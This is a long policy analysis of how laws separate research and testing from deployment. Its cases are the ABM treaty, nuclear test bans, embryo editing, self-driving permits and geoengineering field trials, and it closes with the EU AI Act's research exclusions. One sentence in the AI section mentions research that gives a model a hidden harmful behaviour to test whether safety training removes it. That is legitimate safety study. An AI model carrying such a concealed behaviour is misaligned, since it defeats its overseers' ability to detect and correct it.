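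SDI's planners made heavy use of this. They proposed an experiment called Zenith Star, which never flew. It would have put a laser of about two megawatts into orbit with a four-metre mirror and fired it at rockets. The laser would have been bright enough to destroy existing missiles hundreds of kilometres away. In 1988 the Defense Department concluded that the plan complied with the treaty, partly because the target rockets would be accelerating downwards instead of upwards, the laser turned too slowly to follow most missiles, and its batteries would last half an hour and then need a day to recharge. A Soviet observer might have seen a laser in space destroy a rocket, but could not have checked the batteries.

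Brent Scowcroft, who later became national security adviser, suggested a better test: whether the United States would object if it saw the Soviets do the same thing. Zenith Star would clearly have failed it. The test is useful because it makes the legal question depend on what an outsider can observe, which was the reason for drawing the line at field testing.

The treaty also stopped some work that posed little threat to its purpose. Nobody thought it was meant to prevent defences against short-range missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense* complained that the treaty's supporters would forbid any test of a space-based interceptor, even against a short-range target. They had a reason, since an interceptor in orbit that can hit a short-range missile may well be able to hit a long-range one. But the ban would also have stopped an engineer who wanted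 only a short-range defence from running the test.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, which ended six months later. According to the Arms Control Association, which opposed the decision, he based it on the claim that the treaty blocked necessary testing. An analysis published by PBS disputed this, arguing that development of a national defence could continue for many years within the treaty because it allowed unlimited flight tests of fixed, land-based systems at agreed ranges. Both claims were partly right. The administration also wanted to test mobile and sea-based systems, and Article V had been written to stop those tests.

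### Peaceful nuclear explosions

On 18 May 1974 India set off a plutonium device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". EBSCO's *India Joins the Nuclear Club* records that the official purpose was economic. This was more plausible then than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers had used nuclear explosives to dig craters and free trapped gas. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India had not signed, promised the benefits of such explosions to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

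The project had a military side from early on. IDSA, an Indian defence institute, traces it to a 1965 programme meant to provide a basis for keeping the weapons option open. ORF, an Indian research foundation, notes that the plutonium came from a reactor Canada had supplied. Countries that exported nuclear technology responded by tightening their controls.

India did not test again until 1998. *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that India's inaction until at least 1983 challenged the assumption that any country able to build nuclear weapons will build them. That inaction makes the declared purpose a little more believable, but the explosion was just as useful to a weapons designer, because an explosive for excavation compresses plutonium in the same way as a bomb. After 1974, Indian scientists knew that their design worked, whatever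 their government meant to do with it.

A rule based on purpose works poorly when a test yields the same knowledge whatever its purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union had effectively accepted this by 1976, when they agreed to limit individual peaceful explosions to 150 kilotons, the same ceiling as for weapon tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further, forbidding "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", as quoted in Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*. China had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, but the negotiators agreed only that a future conference might consider one, by consensus, if it could rule out any military benefit.

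India objected that the treaty's ban was too narrow. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, wanted the word "explosion" removed so that the treaty would also cover laboratory tests and computer simulations. She could fairly argue that countries with a long record of tests had data to check their simulations against, while other countries would have none. But a ban on simulation would have required inspectors to read scientists' computer files, and the nuclear powers would never have agreed to that. The treaty is therefore better at stopping a newcomer from proving a design than at stopping an established power from maintaining one.

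### The dispute over very low yields

The treaty does not define "explosion". In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes k further splits on average, one split leads to kⁿ splits in the nth round. If k is 0.9, a thousand splits fall to fewer than one after 66 rounds. If k is 2, one split leads within about 77 rounds, or roughly a millionth of a second, to enough splits to release the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. A reaction with k above 1 is called supercritical.

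According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the negotiators all understood the treaty to ban any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, a rule known as the zero-yield standard. It still permits subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without letting the chain reaction sustain itself. The standard is recent. Before 1995, according to Small Wars Journal, the United States called its own low-yield explosions "experiments".

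The standard is clear in physics but hard for outsiders to apply. If k rises above 1 only briefly, the plutonium may release less energy than the ordinary explosive around it. A distant seismometer would record much the same signal from such a test as from a legal one in the same tunnel. A government can also hide a larger test by setting it off in a big underground cavity. This method, called decoupling, can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70, so a 1,000-tonne explosion could look like one of about 14 tonnes.

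In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a decoupled explosion on 22 June 2020. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, attributes the claim to Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state. Another American official cited data from Kazakhstan, according to SpaceWar. China called the accusation completely groundless. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had detected no explosion consistent with the claim, Asia Times reported.

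The public evidence does not settle the matter. No other government had confirmed the accusation when PISM reviewed it. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the State Department's April 2025 report on arms control compliance did not mention a Chinese test, although it repeated an accusation that Russia had conducted supercritical tests. That omission is a reason for caution about the claim. The lack of a detection by the network is only weak evidence against the claim, because decoupling is meant to avoid detection.

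An inspection of the site might have helped in 2020, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. All three have claimed to observe a voluntary halt to testing.

This uncertainty could lead governments to believe that the others conduct tiny supercritical tests, and to conduct their own. The zero-yield standard could then collapse without an explosion that the public would notice. In late 2025 President Trump ordered preparations to resume American testing "on an equal basis", and an official explained in February that China and Russia had set the standard to be matched. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) reports that officials in the first Trump administration debated a return to explosive testing in 2020, as leverage in arms negotiations.

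### The transfer of an edited embryo

Many laws on editing human embryos draw the line at transfer, the moment when a doctor places an embryo in a uterus. In Britain, scientists with a licence may edit embryos and study them for up to 14 days. They may not transfer them, because the law allows clinics to transfer only a "permitted embryo", which excludes any embryo with altered nuclear DNA. In 2016 the British regulator licensed the biologist Kathy Niakan to edit embryos to study early development.

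The American restriction works indirectly. In 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration, which must authorise clinical trials, from considering any application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic change, and it has kept renewing the ban in annual spending laws. Privately funded laboratory work remains legal in many states. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions. No country expressly permitted it.

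Embryo transfer is a suitable limit for a research-only restriction because scientists can learn a good deal from laboratory work before it. In 2020 Dieter Egli and his colleagues at Columbia University reported that cutting a gene in human embryos often caused them to lose part or all of the chromosome that carried it. This was a strong reason not to attempt a pregnancy by this method, and the researchers could discover it without a child being born. However, laboratory work on embryos cannot show whether a person would be healthy at five or at fifty.

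Drug developers deal with that kind of uncertainty by giving a few volunteers a low dose and stopping if it harms them. Embryo editing can't be tested this way, because the first successful clinical trial produces a person who carries the change for life, may pass it on, and never agreed to take part. For that person the trial has all the physical effects of ordinary clinical use, so it is a de facto deployment even if it involves only one family. An international commission convened by the American and British science academies accepted much of this in 2020 and concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy until laboratory evidence showed that scientists could make precise changes reliably, without unwanted ones. As with self-spreading gene drives, the decision about use has to come before the first trial.

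In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, ignored these limits and edited embryos for couples in which the man had HIV. He hoped to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus commonly uses to enter cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls that autumn, and another had a child the following year. The children had little to gain, since clinics could already prevent infection from the father by washing the sperm. The twins' edits also did not reproduce the natural variant that protects some people against HIV.

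Chinese health regulations already prohibited the transfer of an edited embryo, but their penalties were weak. He Jiankui's team had forged an ethics approval, and the public learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made the transfer a specific crime.

The case shows that an event can be clearly defined and still be hard to detect. Transferring an edited embryo looks the same as any other embryo transfer, and fertility clinics perform huge numbers of them. A regulator has to learn of a violation from clinic records, staff who know what they are handling, or a scientist who wants credit. By then, a child may already have been born, which no penalty can undo.

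In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. But that year a company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million from investors to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and another, Manhattan Genomics, set out plans to prevent inherited disease. Preventive said it would not proceed to pregnancies unless research established that this was safe. A rule against transferring edited embryos to a uterus applies only at the last step of such work. Before then, a company could perfect the editing, recruit doctors and look for a country that would permit a trial.

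The rule also blocks treatments that lawmakers may not have had in mind. British law makes an exception for mitochondrial donation, in which doctors replace an embryo's faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, with a donor's healthy ones. In July 2025 a team in Newcastle reported the birth of eight children after the procedure. The American clause prevents regulators from considering a trial, because girls born after the procedure could pass the change on to their children. Lawmakers could add an exception, as Britain did, but they would then have to judge treatments one by one.

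### California's permits for self-driving cars

California allows self-driving cars to be tested on the same streets where they are deployed, and distinguishes testing from deployment mainly by who may use the car and whether anyone pays. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment. A company with a testing permit may carry members of the public, but it may not charge them or accept other compensation. With a deployment permit, it can offer the vehicle to the public commercially.

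A company that wants to run a taxi service also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission issues pilot permits, under which rides are free, and deployment permits, which allow fares. In August 2023 it let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

A ban on fares is easy to check, since an inspector can order a ride. It also denies a company that is still testing one of the benefits of deployment, much as the London Protocol's amendment would stop anyone from selling carbon credits from an experiment. The ban doesn't protect pedestrians, because the car poses the same risk to them whether or not the passenger has paid. To protect people on the road, California relies on separate conditions, such as insurance, trained test drivers and collision reports. In April 2025 the department proposed adding minimum test mileages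 for each stage, although proving that a car is safe may take far more miles than any permit requires.

The state can also take back a permit and end a trial completely, which makes it less risky to allow realistic trials. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's permits for both driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The cars stopped carrying passengers at once.

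### Driver assistance outside the testing rules

These permits apply only to autonomous vehicles, which California defines as vehicles with technology that can drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. Driver assistance falls outside the definition because a person must watch the road throughout. A company that describes its system as driver assistance can therefore try to run trials on public roads without a testing permit.

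In December 2016, Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos. It argued that it needed no permit because an employee in each car had to monitor it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles replied that the cars needed a testing permit because they carried autonomous technology under development, and within a week it had revoked the registration of 16 vehicles. California had enforced its rule successfully, but Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required much less of the company. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars there killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg.

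Tesla has used the same distinction with more success. Customers using its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software must keep watching the road, so California treats the system as driver assistance. Tesla can therefore use data from customers' driving to improve the software without filing the test reports California requires of permit holders. In the summer of 2025, it also began offering paid rides around San Francisco, with employees behind the wheel using the software. Tesla could not have charged fares if the state had classed those cars as autonomous test vehicles.

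Tesla's position has some merit. The person in the driver's seat is legally responsible for the car, and a rule that covered every system requiring supervision would also cover ordinary lane-keeping. But a company can use the same supervised miles to help develop a car that needs no supervision, and the distinction is clearer in law than it is to other drivers on the road. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's names for its systems had misled buyers about what the cars could do.

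California could close much of the gap by asking whether a company is using a supervised system to develop an autonomous one. It rejected Uber's argument on roughly that basis. But the regulator would again be judging purpose, which the permit rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Comparing the four lines

| Restricted event | How outsiders can learn of it | Harmless or useful work it can stop | Preparation it allows |
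|---|---|---|---|
| Field test of a mobile or space-based missile defence | Satellites and radar | Tests against short-range missiles | Laboratory work on the same weapon |
| Nuclear explosion | Seismometers and traces of radioactive gas | Excavation with nuclear explosives | Simulation and subcritical experiments |
| Transfer of an edited embryo | Clinic records and witnesses | Mitochondrial donation, where there is no exception | Editing embryos in a dish |
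| Paid rides in a self-driving car without a deployment permit | Ordering a ride | Trials of how passengers respond to fares | Free rides and driver assistance |

These rules are easier to enforce than a purpose test because a regulator only needs to establish what happened, not why. This advantage is greatest when the event is large and public, and it shrinks when the event can be very small, as with low-yield explosions, or looks ordinary, as with an embryo transfer.

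The time between the event and the harm matters at least as much. A country that field-tested a space weapon in 1980 would still have needed years to build a nationwide defence, so its rival would have had time to protest or respond. An edited embryo may become a child nine months after transfer, and there is no acceptable way to reverse the experiment in the meantime. A rule triggered only when the harm occurs can deter people and support a prosecution, but it gives no useful warning. AI laws triggered by release to third parties raise a similar concern, since a model may be fully capable before anyone outside the company has access to it.

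Event rules avoid arguments about motives, but they tend to lead to arguments about definitions instead. Lawyers disputed whether a laser was an ABM component, whether a brief chain reaction was an explosion, and whether a car with a watchful employee was autonomous. In each case, someone could gain by choosing the narrower description. A regulator could check for this by adapting Scowcroft's question and asking whether a company would accept the same description from a competitor.

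Governments can also require disclosure of work that is close to what a rule prohibits, without banning that work. During the Cold War, arms control specialists proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union announce missile defence tests in advance, exchange data about ambiguous devices and let observers attend. A fertility regulator could require a register of every edited embryo and what became of it, and California could require test data for advanced driver assistance. Outsiders would then learn about preparation while they still had time to act, and scientists could continue work that turned out to be harmless.

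## Whether permitted research makes deployment harder to refuse

In September 2011 a group of British scientists announced plans to float a tethered balloon a kilometre up and pump a few dozen litres of water to it through a hose. The water would come out as a mist and evaporate before reaching the ground. Almost nobody thought this dangerous, and no reasonable limit on size or materials would have stopped it. But the scientists also called it the first field test of a geoengineering technology in Britain. Disclosure did not reassure campaigners, who already knew what the test involved and fought it because of what it might lead to.

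Critics objected that a harmless test can make later deployment hard to refuse. If years of research show that a technology is safe and useful, governments will find it harder to refuse, and they should. The slippery-slope argument is the further claim that research weakens a government's ability to refuse even when the evidence does not favour deployment.

### How research could build momentum

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma behind this argument. While a technology is new, a society can control it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become slow and expensive. A research-only restriction is meant to avoid this dilemma by producing the knowledge before anyone commits to the technology. Opponents of testing reply that commitment grows as the research produces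 that knowledge.

A long research programme employs scientists, engineers and officials whose next grant depends on the question staying open, and governments will ask the same people whether to continue. This is a conflict of interest, though a mild one for academics, who can publish a negative result and move to another subject.

Companies have less freedom to stop at research. A firm with one product and investors to repay needs customers, and a patent on a spraying device earns the most if the device is used. AI developers feel similar pressure to release models they have paid to train.

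The equipment and skills that research produces make deployment harder to refuse mainly when the tests are large. The 2011 balloon test would have left a hose and some data. Reflective's 25,000-tonne release would leave much of what deployment needs, so a later government could start much sooner and more cheaply. If that government decided to stop instead, it would have to cancel contracts and dismiss staff. This political difficulty is separate from the rebound in warming after an abrupt end to deployment, which small tests cannot cause.

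People may also get used to the idea. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day summit in Reykjavik that October, where more than 250 people discussed deliberate intervention in the climate, a subject most scientists and policymakers had long avoided. But the organiser attributed the new interest to failing climate policy and Donald Trump's second election, not to the results of any experiment.

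### Geoengineering as a social experiment

In *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, Stilgoe (2015) doubts that research can be cleanly separated from deployment. Scientists have no second Earth to use as a control, so even a full deployment would be an experiment with an uncertain outcome. A small field test is part of the same social experiment, because it affects what scientists, investors and the public take for granted about the technology. Numerical thresholds like Parson and Keith's measure only the physical disturbance, so they don't account for this effect.

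Stilgoe's example is the 2011 balloon from the SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Researchers had mostly assumed that stratospheric cooling would be cheap and easy, and had used models to study its effects. SPICE brought in engineers and treated cost and feasibility as open questions. David Keith objected that this was the wrong place to start, because delivery was already cheap and the serious problems were control and environmental risk. Stilgoe thinks the engineers were challenging an account that made the technology seem inevitable. In his view, an engineering test can reduce momentum toward deployment by showing that a supposedly easy technology is hard.

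He wants scientists to answer for their intentions and the future they are helping to create, and to let other people help decide what an experiment is for. He does not conclude that governments should ban such tests. His approach would improve many projects, but it gives a regulator little help in deciding when to refuse one.

### The proposed non-use agreement

In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed that governments refuse solar geoengineering in advance through an international non-use agreement. Governments that joined would ban outdoor experiments in their jurisdictions, stop funding the technology's development and grant no patents on it. They would also promise not to deploy it if someone else developed it, and would oppose its adoption as a policy option in international bodies. Hundreds of academics signed a supporting letter, and in 2023 African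 environment ministers called for a non-use mechanism.

Heatmap describes the proposal as a call to end public funding for scientific research into the field. This is slightly too broad, because the proposal targets the development of the technology and does not cover atmospheric and climate research in general.

Its supporters argue that no existing institution could control the planet's temperature fairly, and that the prospect of such control gives governments and fossil fuel companies an excuse to delay cutting emissions. If they are right about control, better data on particles have little value, and any momentum toward deployment from collecting them does only harm. Someone who thinks fair control might be possible in thirty years has a reason to want the data. Much of the dispute over small experiments therefore comes from a disagreement about world politics.

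The agreement would also deal with the problem that momentum is hard to notice while it builds. A government that plans to stop at a later stage will have to overcome opposition from people who by then have jobs and money at stake. A ban on the first outdoor test would take effect before most of these people have anything to lose.

### The case for testing

Defenders of research argue that someone might deploy anyway. Suppose that in 2045 a series of failed harvests persuades a large country to cool the planet. If governments have prevented all outdoor tests, that country can choose only among untested methods, and its neighbours will have no independent evidence to support an objection. Symes (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, written for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose cooling programme he directs. He says that a lack of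 objective evidence risks deployment without proper deliberation or public scrutiny. Even a country that never wants to use the technology might need to know how another country's use would affect it.

Experiments can also provide evidence against a technology. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, complains that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could ever use stratospheric aerosols responsibly or should rule them out. She introduces Reflective's plan, which sets out 45 research activities by working backwards from that decision. On this view, refusing to test leaves the option open indefinitely, because nobody can show that it fails.

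Small tests can't provide all the benefits claimed in the emergency argument. They can't measure how the monsoon would respond, so the country in 2045 would still be guessing about rainfall. Good engineering data might even make its government overconfident. A programme can rule out a technology only if its funders will act on bad results, which they are more likely to do if they decide beforehand which results would end the programme.

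Ocean fertilization is the best evidence that permitted research can weaken the case for deployment. *Taking it outside* (Low, Baum and Sovacool, 2022) recounts that scientific institutions carried out around a dozen iron fertilization experiments between 1993 and 2005. In 2009 campaigners persuaded the German government to halt another, a German and Indian experiment called Lohafex, for independent reviews. The team then went ahead and reported plainly that most of the carbon taken up by the algae stayed out of the air only temporarily. Commercial interest, which protests had already weakened, declined further.

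The same history also partly supports the other side. During the 2000s, companies hoping to sell carbon credits formed alongside the scientific experiments, and one of them, Planktos, planned in 2007 to fertilize 10,000 square kilometres near the Galapagos. Research helped to create this commercial interest and later helped to reduce it, but the Haida project still went ahead three years after Lohafex, despite that experiment's discouraging result.

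### What happened to SPICE, SCoPEx and the Alameda trial

The SPICE balloon never flew. British research councils had given the whole project about £1.6 million, mostly for laboratory work and modelling, and required the team to satisfy a review panel on five technical and social criteria before the outdoor test. In 2012 the project's leaders cancelled the test before the panel had finished. They cited poor governance of the field and a patent application that people involved in the project had filed on part of the delivery system. Campaigners also claimed credit for the cancellation. The project's former leader, Matthew Watson, now has ARIA funding to fly monitoring drones through volcanic plumes, so some of the expertise survived, though it is being used for measurement rather than delivery.

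When Keith and Parson proposed their thresholds, Keith was developing Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). A propelled balloon would have released up to about two kilograms of material, such as chalk dust, at an altitude of 20 kilometres and flown back through the plume to measure it. Harvard and private donors, including Bill Gates, paid for the project. In 2021 the team planned a flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing any material. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected that nobody had sought their agreement and that the flight could not be separated from the project's wider aims. The team suspended the flight, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that the experiment would not go ahead.

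In April 2024 a privately funded University of Washington team began a marine cloud brightening trial in Alameda, California, spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier, to see how the plume behaved. City officials learned of it late and ordered a halt in May. Their consultants found no measurable health risk, but in June the city council voted unanimously not to let it resume. The trial was too small to brighten any clouds, but it was part of a wider project with a three-stage plan. In 2025 E&E News reported on documents in which the team discussed a later test over some 10,000 square kilometres of ocean. The slippery-slope argument, that small tests lead to larger ones, at least accurately described what the researchers hoped to do next.

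### ARIA's experiments and Stardust

ARIA's programme has gone further than any of these. It has a budget of £56.8 million, spread over 22 research teams, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*. The five projects with outdoor experiments account for nearly half of that budget, according to *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*. The agency described their status in August 2026 as follows:

| Experiment | Outdoor scale | Status |
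|---|---|---|
| Thickening Arctic sea ice in Canada by pumping seawater onto it | 0.1 square kilometres, growing to as much as 1 | Began in January 2026 |
| Spraying seawater to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef | Effects gone within 24 hours | Continues an existing Australian project |
| Spraying seawater in Britain | Bursts of 5 to 10 minutes at first | Not before 2028, and needs further funding |
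| Charging fog with electrodes on drones in Britain | About a football field | Equipment tests in winter 2026, first experiment a year later if approved |
| Exposing mineral dusts in the stratosphere inside a glider's container | Milligrams, with no release | Planning, with no site confirmed |

ARIA has tried to limit some of the ways research could build momentum toward deployment. Each experiment must be short, with effects that are reversible or gone within a day. Teams must publish their data and let others use any patents free of charge for research, though not for commercial development. An outside committee reviews each plan, and ARIA has promised to publish the committee's advice. ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approving the sea-ice experiment that December, provided that it complied with the law and indigenous rights and the team kept working with local communities.

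The agency also says that it does not fund research to facilitate deployment, which is difficult to reconcile with the sea-ice work. Its Cambridge partner, the Centre for Climate Repair (2026), plans to evaluate how the method might "scale operationally" in different parts of the Arctic. Mongabay's *In the Canadian Arctic an experiment aims to stabilize thinning sea ice* (2026) reports that Real Ice, the start-up doing much of the field work, hopes to expand if the method proves viable and safe. None of this is improper, but the research would help someone deploy the method. ARIA could more accurately promise not to pay for deployment itself.

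Stardust, an American-Israeli company, has never claimed to be neutral about whether solar geoengineering should be used. Three physicists, two of whom had worked for the Israeli government, founded it in March 2023. It is developing a proprietary reflective particle and systems to disperse it from aircraft and monitor it. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million, including $60 million from a round led by the investment firm Lowercarbon Capital. *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* adds that it has lobbied the US Congress and aims for deployment by the end of the decade.

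IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that Stardust planned its first outdoor tests for April 2026. The article predates the planned flights, so it is not evidence that they took place. In September the company's system was still unfinished and it was seeking government customers, but no government was known to have agreed to deploy the system.

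Investment on this scale is new. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British parliament's science office, puts worldwide research funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, half of it public. Over $60 million came from commercial or philanthropic sources in 2025 alone, and Stardust's round would account for most of that.

### Why some experiments provoke opposition

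Physical risk does not explain which projects met opposition. Low and colleagues screened 44 experiments and studied 21 in depth, from ocean fertilization to crushed rock spread on fields. In 2008 Russian scientists released sulphate aerosols in the open air, and campaigners did not notice. In July 2011, two months before the SPICE announcement, an American team finished a study of how particles alter marine clouds off California. The team had presented the work as ordinary atmospheric science, and it drew no protest. Australian researchers tested cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef in 2020 to protect coral, and campaigners responded only afterwards.

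SPICE and SCoPEx, by contrast, were openly about stratospheric geoengineering. Low and colleagues found that a small network of campaign groups, including ETC Group, had developed arguments it could use against almost any such project. The groups argued that the project would start a slide towards global use, harm local people, lack their consent and violate the 2010 decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity. They then put pressure on the host government, which usually wanted to avoid embarrassment. Many scientists shared these criticisms but rarely campaigned, and controversy was most visible when the groups campaigned.

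The study cannot show how often projects meet opposition, because many of its cases were chosen for their controversy and it relied mainly on published material. It still suggests that protest stops projects that announce a connection with geoengineering, even when they release only water or nothing at all, but tends to miss projects described in other ways. Scientists who have seen this happen have a reason to describe their work differently, which is the concealment that Parson and Keith warned about.

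### What the record can establish

The cancellations refute one version of the slippery slope argument, that the first test inevitably leads to the next. A review panel, an indigenous council and a city council all helped stop projects that had money and prominent supporters.

But SPICE and SCoPEx ended before they could build much momentum. They left no fleet, no successful result and no company that depended on them, so they are weak evidence about what would happen after ten years of successful flights. ARIA's programme may eventually provide a better test, particularly if one of its methods works and its funding then runs out.

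Stardust's growth does not show that research leads to deployment. Its largest funding round came after Harvard had given up on SCoPEx, so investors did not need a successful public experiment. Warming and slow cuts in emissions could explain both the public research and the private investment. But decades of publicly funded modelling had made solar geoengineering respectable enough to invest in, and we can't tell from the timing how much that mattered.

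To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which tests stopped for reasons unrelated to demand. The Alameda vote comes close, since a council with no climate policy at stake ended one cloud-brightening trial while similar work continued in Australia. If Australia later deployed the method and California did not, that would be weak evidence that testing had made the difference, because Australia has a dying reef and would want the technology more even without the tests.

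Researchers might learn more from decisions inside a programme. If funders keep paying after a method fails a test they had agreed on beforehand, or ministers justify the next stage by the money already spent, momentum is helping to keep the programme going. If support rises and falls with heatwaves and is no higher in countries with large programmes, demand is the better explanation. Nobody has yet collected this kind of evidence for solar geoengineering.

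Even proof that research makes deployment more likely would not settle whether to permit it. Suppose a technology may have a serious hidden flaw, and governments would deploy it untested with probability q. Tests reveal the flaw, if there is one, with probability d, and governments then refuse. If the tests find nothing, the probability of deployment rises to r. Research then makes it less likely that governments deploy a flawed technology only if

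r/q < 1/(1 − d)

If tests would catch half of all serious flaws, research has to more than double the probability of deployment before it increases this danger. If they would catch only a tenth, a rise of about 11 per cent is enough. The chance that tests would catch a flaw such as a disrupted monsoon may be close to zero.

People who object to any deployment will care about the chance of deployment itself, whether or not there is a flaw. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a flaw, tests would catch half of such flaws, and the probability of deployment would rise from 20 to 35 per cent if the tests found nothing. Testing would then lower the chance of a flawed deployment from 6 to about 5 per cent, but raise the chance of any deployment from 20 to about 30 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how both sides could accept the same facts about momentum and still disagree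 about whether to allow the tests.

### Bans without a research exception

Some American states ban outdoor experiments as well as deployment. Tennessee in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana in 2025, prohibited releasing substances into the air to alter the temperature, the weather or sunlight, with no exception for research. In Florida a violation is a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Supporters in these legislatures were often more worried about "chemtrails", the false belief that ordinary aircraft secretly spray the public, than about research making deployment harder to refuse.

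A state that forbids every release has a practical advantage, because nobody there can exploit disagreement over where research ends. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other actors negotiating over stratospheric aerosols. They never agreed on a framework, and those playing states used the lack of consensus on that boundary to protect experiments at home. Role-play only suggests how real governments would act, but the tactic is plausible.

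The three bans still depend on purpose, though, because they apply to releases made with the "express purpose" of affecting the temperature, weather or sunlight. They would clearly cover a team that sprayed salt to brighten a cloud. A team that released a kilogram of chalk dust to measure how it reacts with ozone could reasonably argue from this wording that it did not intend to affect any of these. The bans also forbid cloud seeding for rain outright, although it has little to do with cooling the planet.

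These laws also do not restrict modelling or laboratory work, so expertise can still build up, and a company can move its flights to another state. If another country deployed stratospheric aerosols, they would spread over Florida too, and the legislature would have prevented the state's scientists from doing the outdoor tests that might have shown what to expect.

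## How AI laws separate research, testing and deployment

AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly impose duties on deployment instead of forbidding it. A developer releasing a frontier model may have to assess its risks and publish a report, but it rarely needs permission. These laws still have to separate research and testing from deployment, and a developer can avoid some duties by describing a release as a test.

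The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also restricts some AI systems to research. Article 5 forbids selling or using AI for certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. A laboratory may still build and study such a system, as long as nobody sells it or puts it into use.

### The two research exclusions in the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets the Act's scope, contains two exclusions for research and development. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, if they were specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Article 2 Scope*.

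The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on what the system is for, and it continues to apply while people use the system. A model that simulates how fruit flies walk can stay outside the Act as long as scientists use it only to study flies. The exemption in Article 2(8) also covers work on commercial products, but only until the product comes into use.

The Act defines that moment in two ways. Placing a system or model on the market means supplying it on the Union market for the first time, for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose. The second definition covers only systems, which combine one or more models (the trained networks) with the software and connections that let people use them.

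The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25, one of the explanatory notes in its preamble (reproduced on the website AI Act Explorer), contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which gets only the temporary exclusion in Article 2(8). Under the recital, the Act still covers any other AI system that people use for research, such as a commercial chatbot that a chemist consults.

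Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, looks for a clearer distinction in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include trials in a pilot plant or a full-scale factory. By analogy, scientific AI research would be contained, fairly small, and not aimed at better products. Giving a model a hidden harmful behaviour to see whether safety training removes it would probably qualify, but making the training process for the next commercial model more efficient would not.

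This comparison gives regulators a starting point, but the limit on quantity does not carry over well to AI. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is enormous yet plainly scientific. The EU's data protection regulation also interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. Without a size limit, a regulator has to rely on the purpose of the work, but a frontier developer can often truthfully call a study science while planning to use the results in its next product.

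### Testing in real-world conditions

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions from the Act. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, but only if the developer meets all the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60. Otherwise, the test may legally be a deployment.

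Articles 57 to 59 concern regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised testing programmes, not isolated computing environments. The developer and a national authority agree on a plan to develop and test a system for a limited time. The plan may include trials in real-world conditions. The authority can suspend the work if it finds a significant risk that nobody can mitigate. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from fines under the Act, but remains liable for any damage it causes. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data for certain projects in the public interest.

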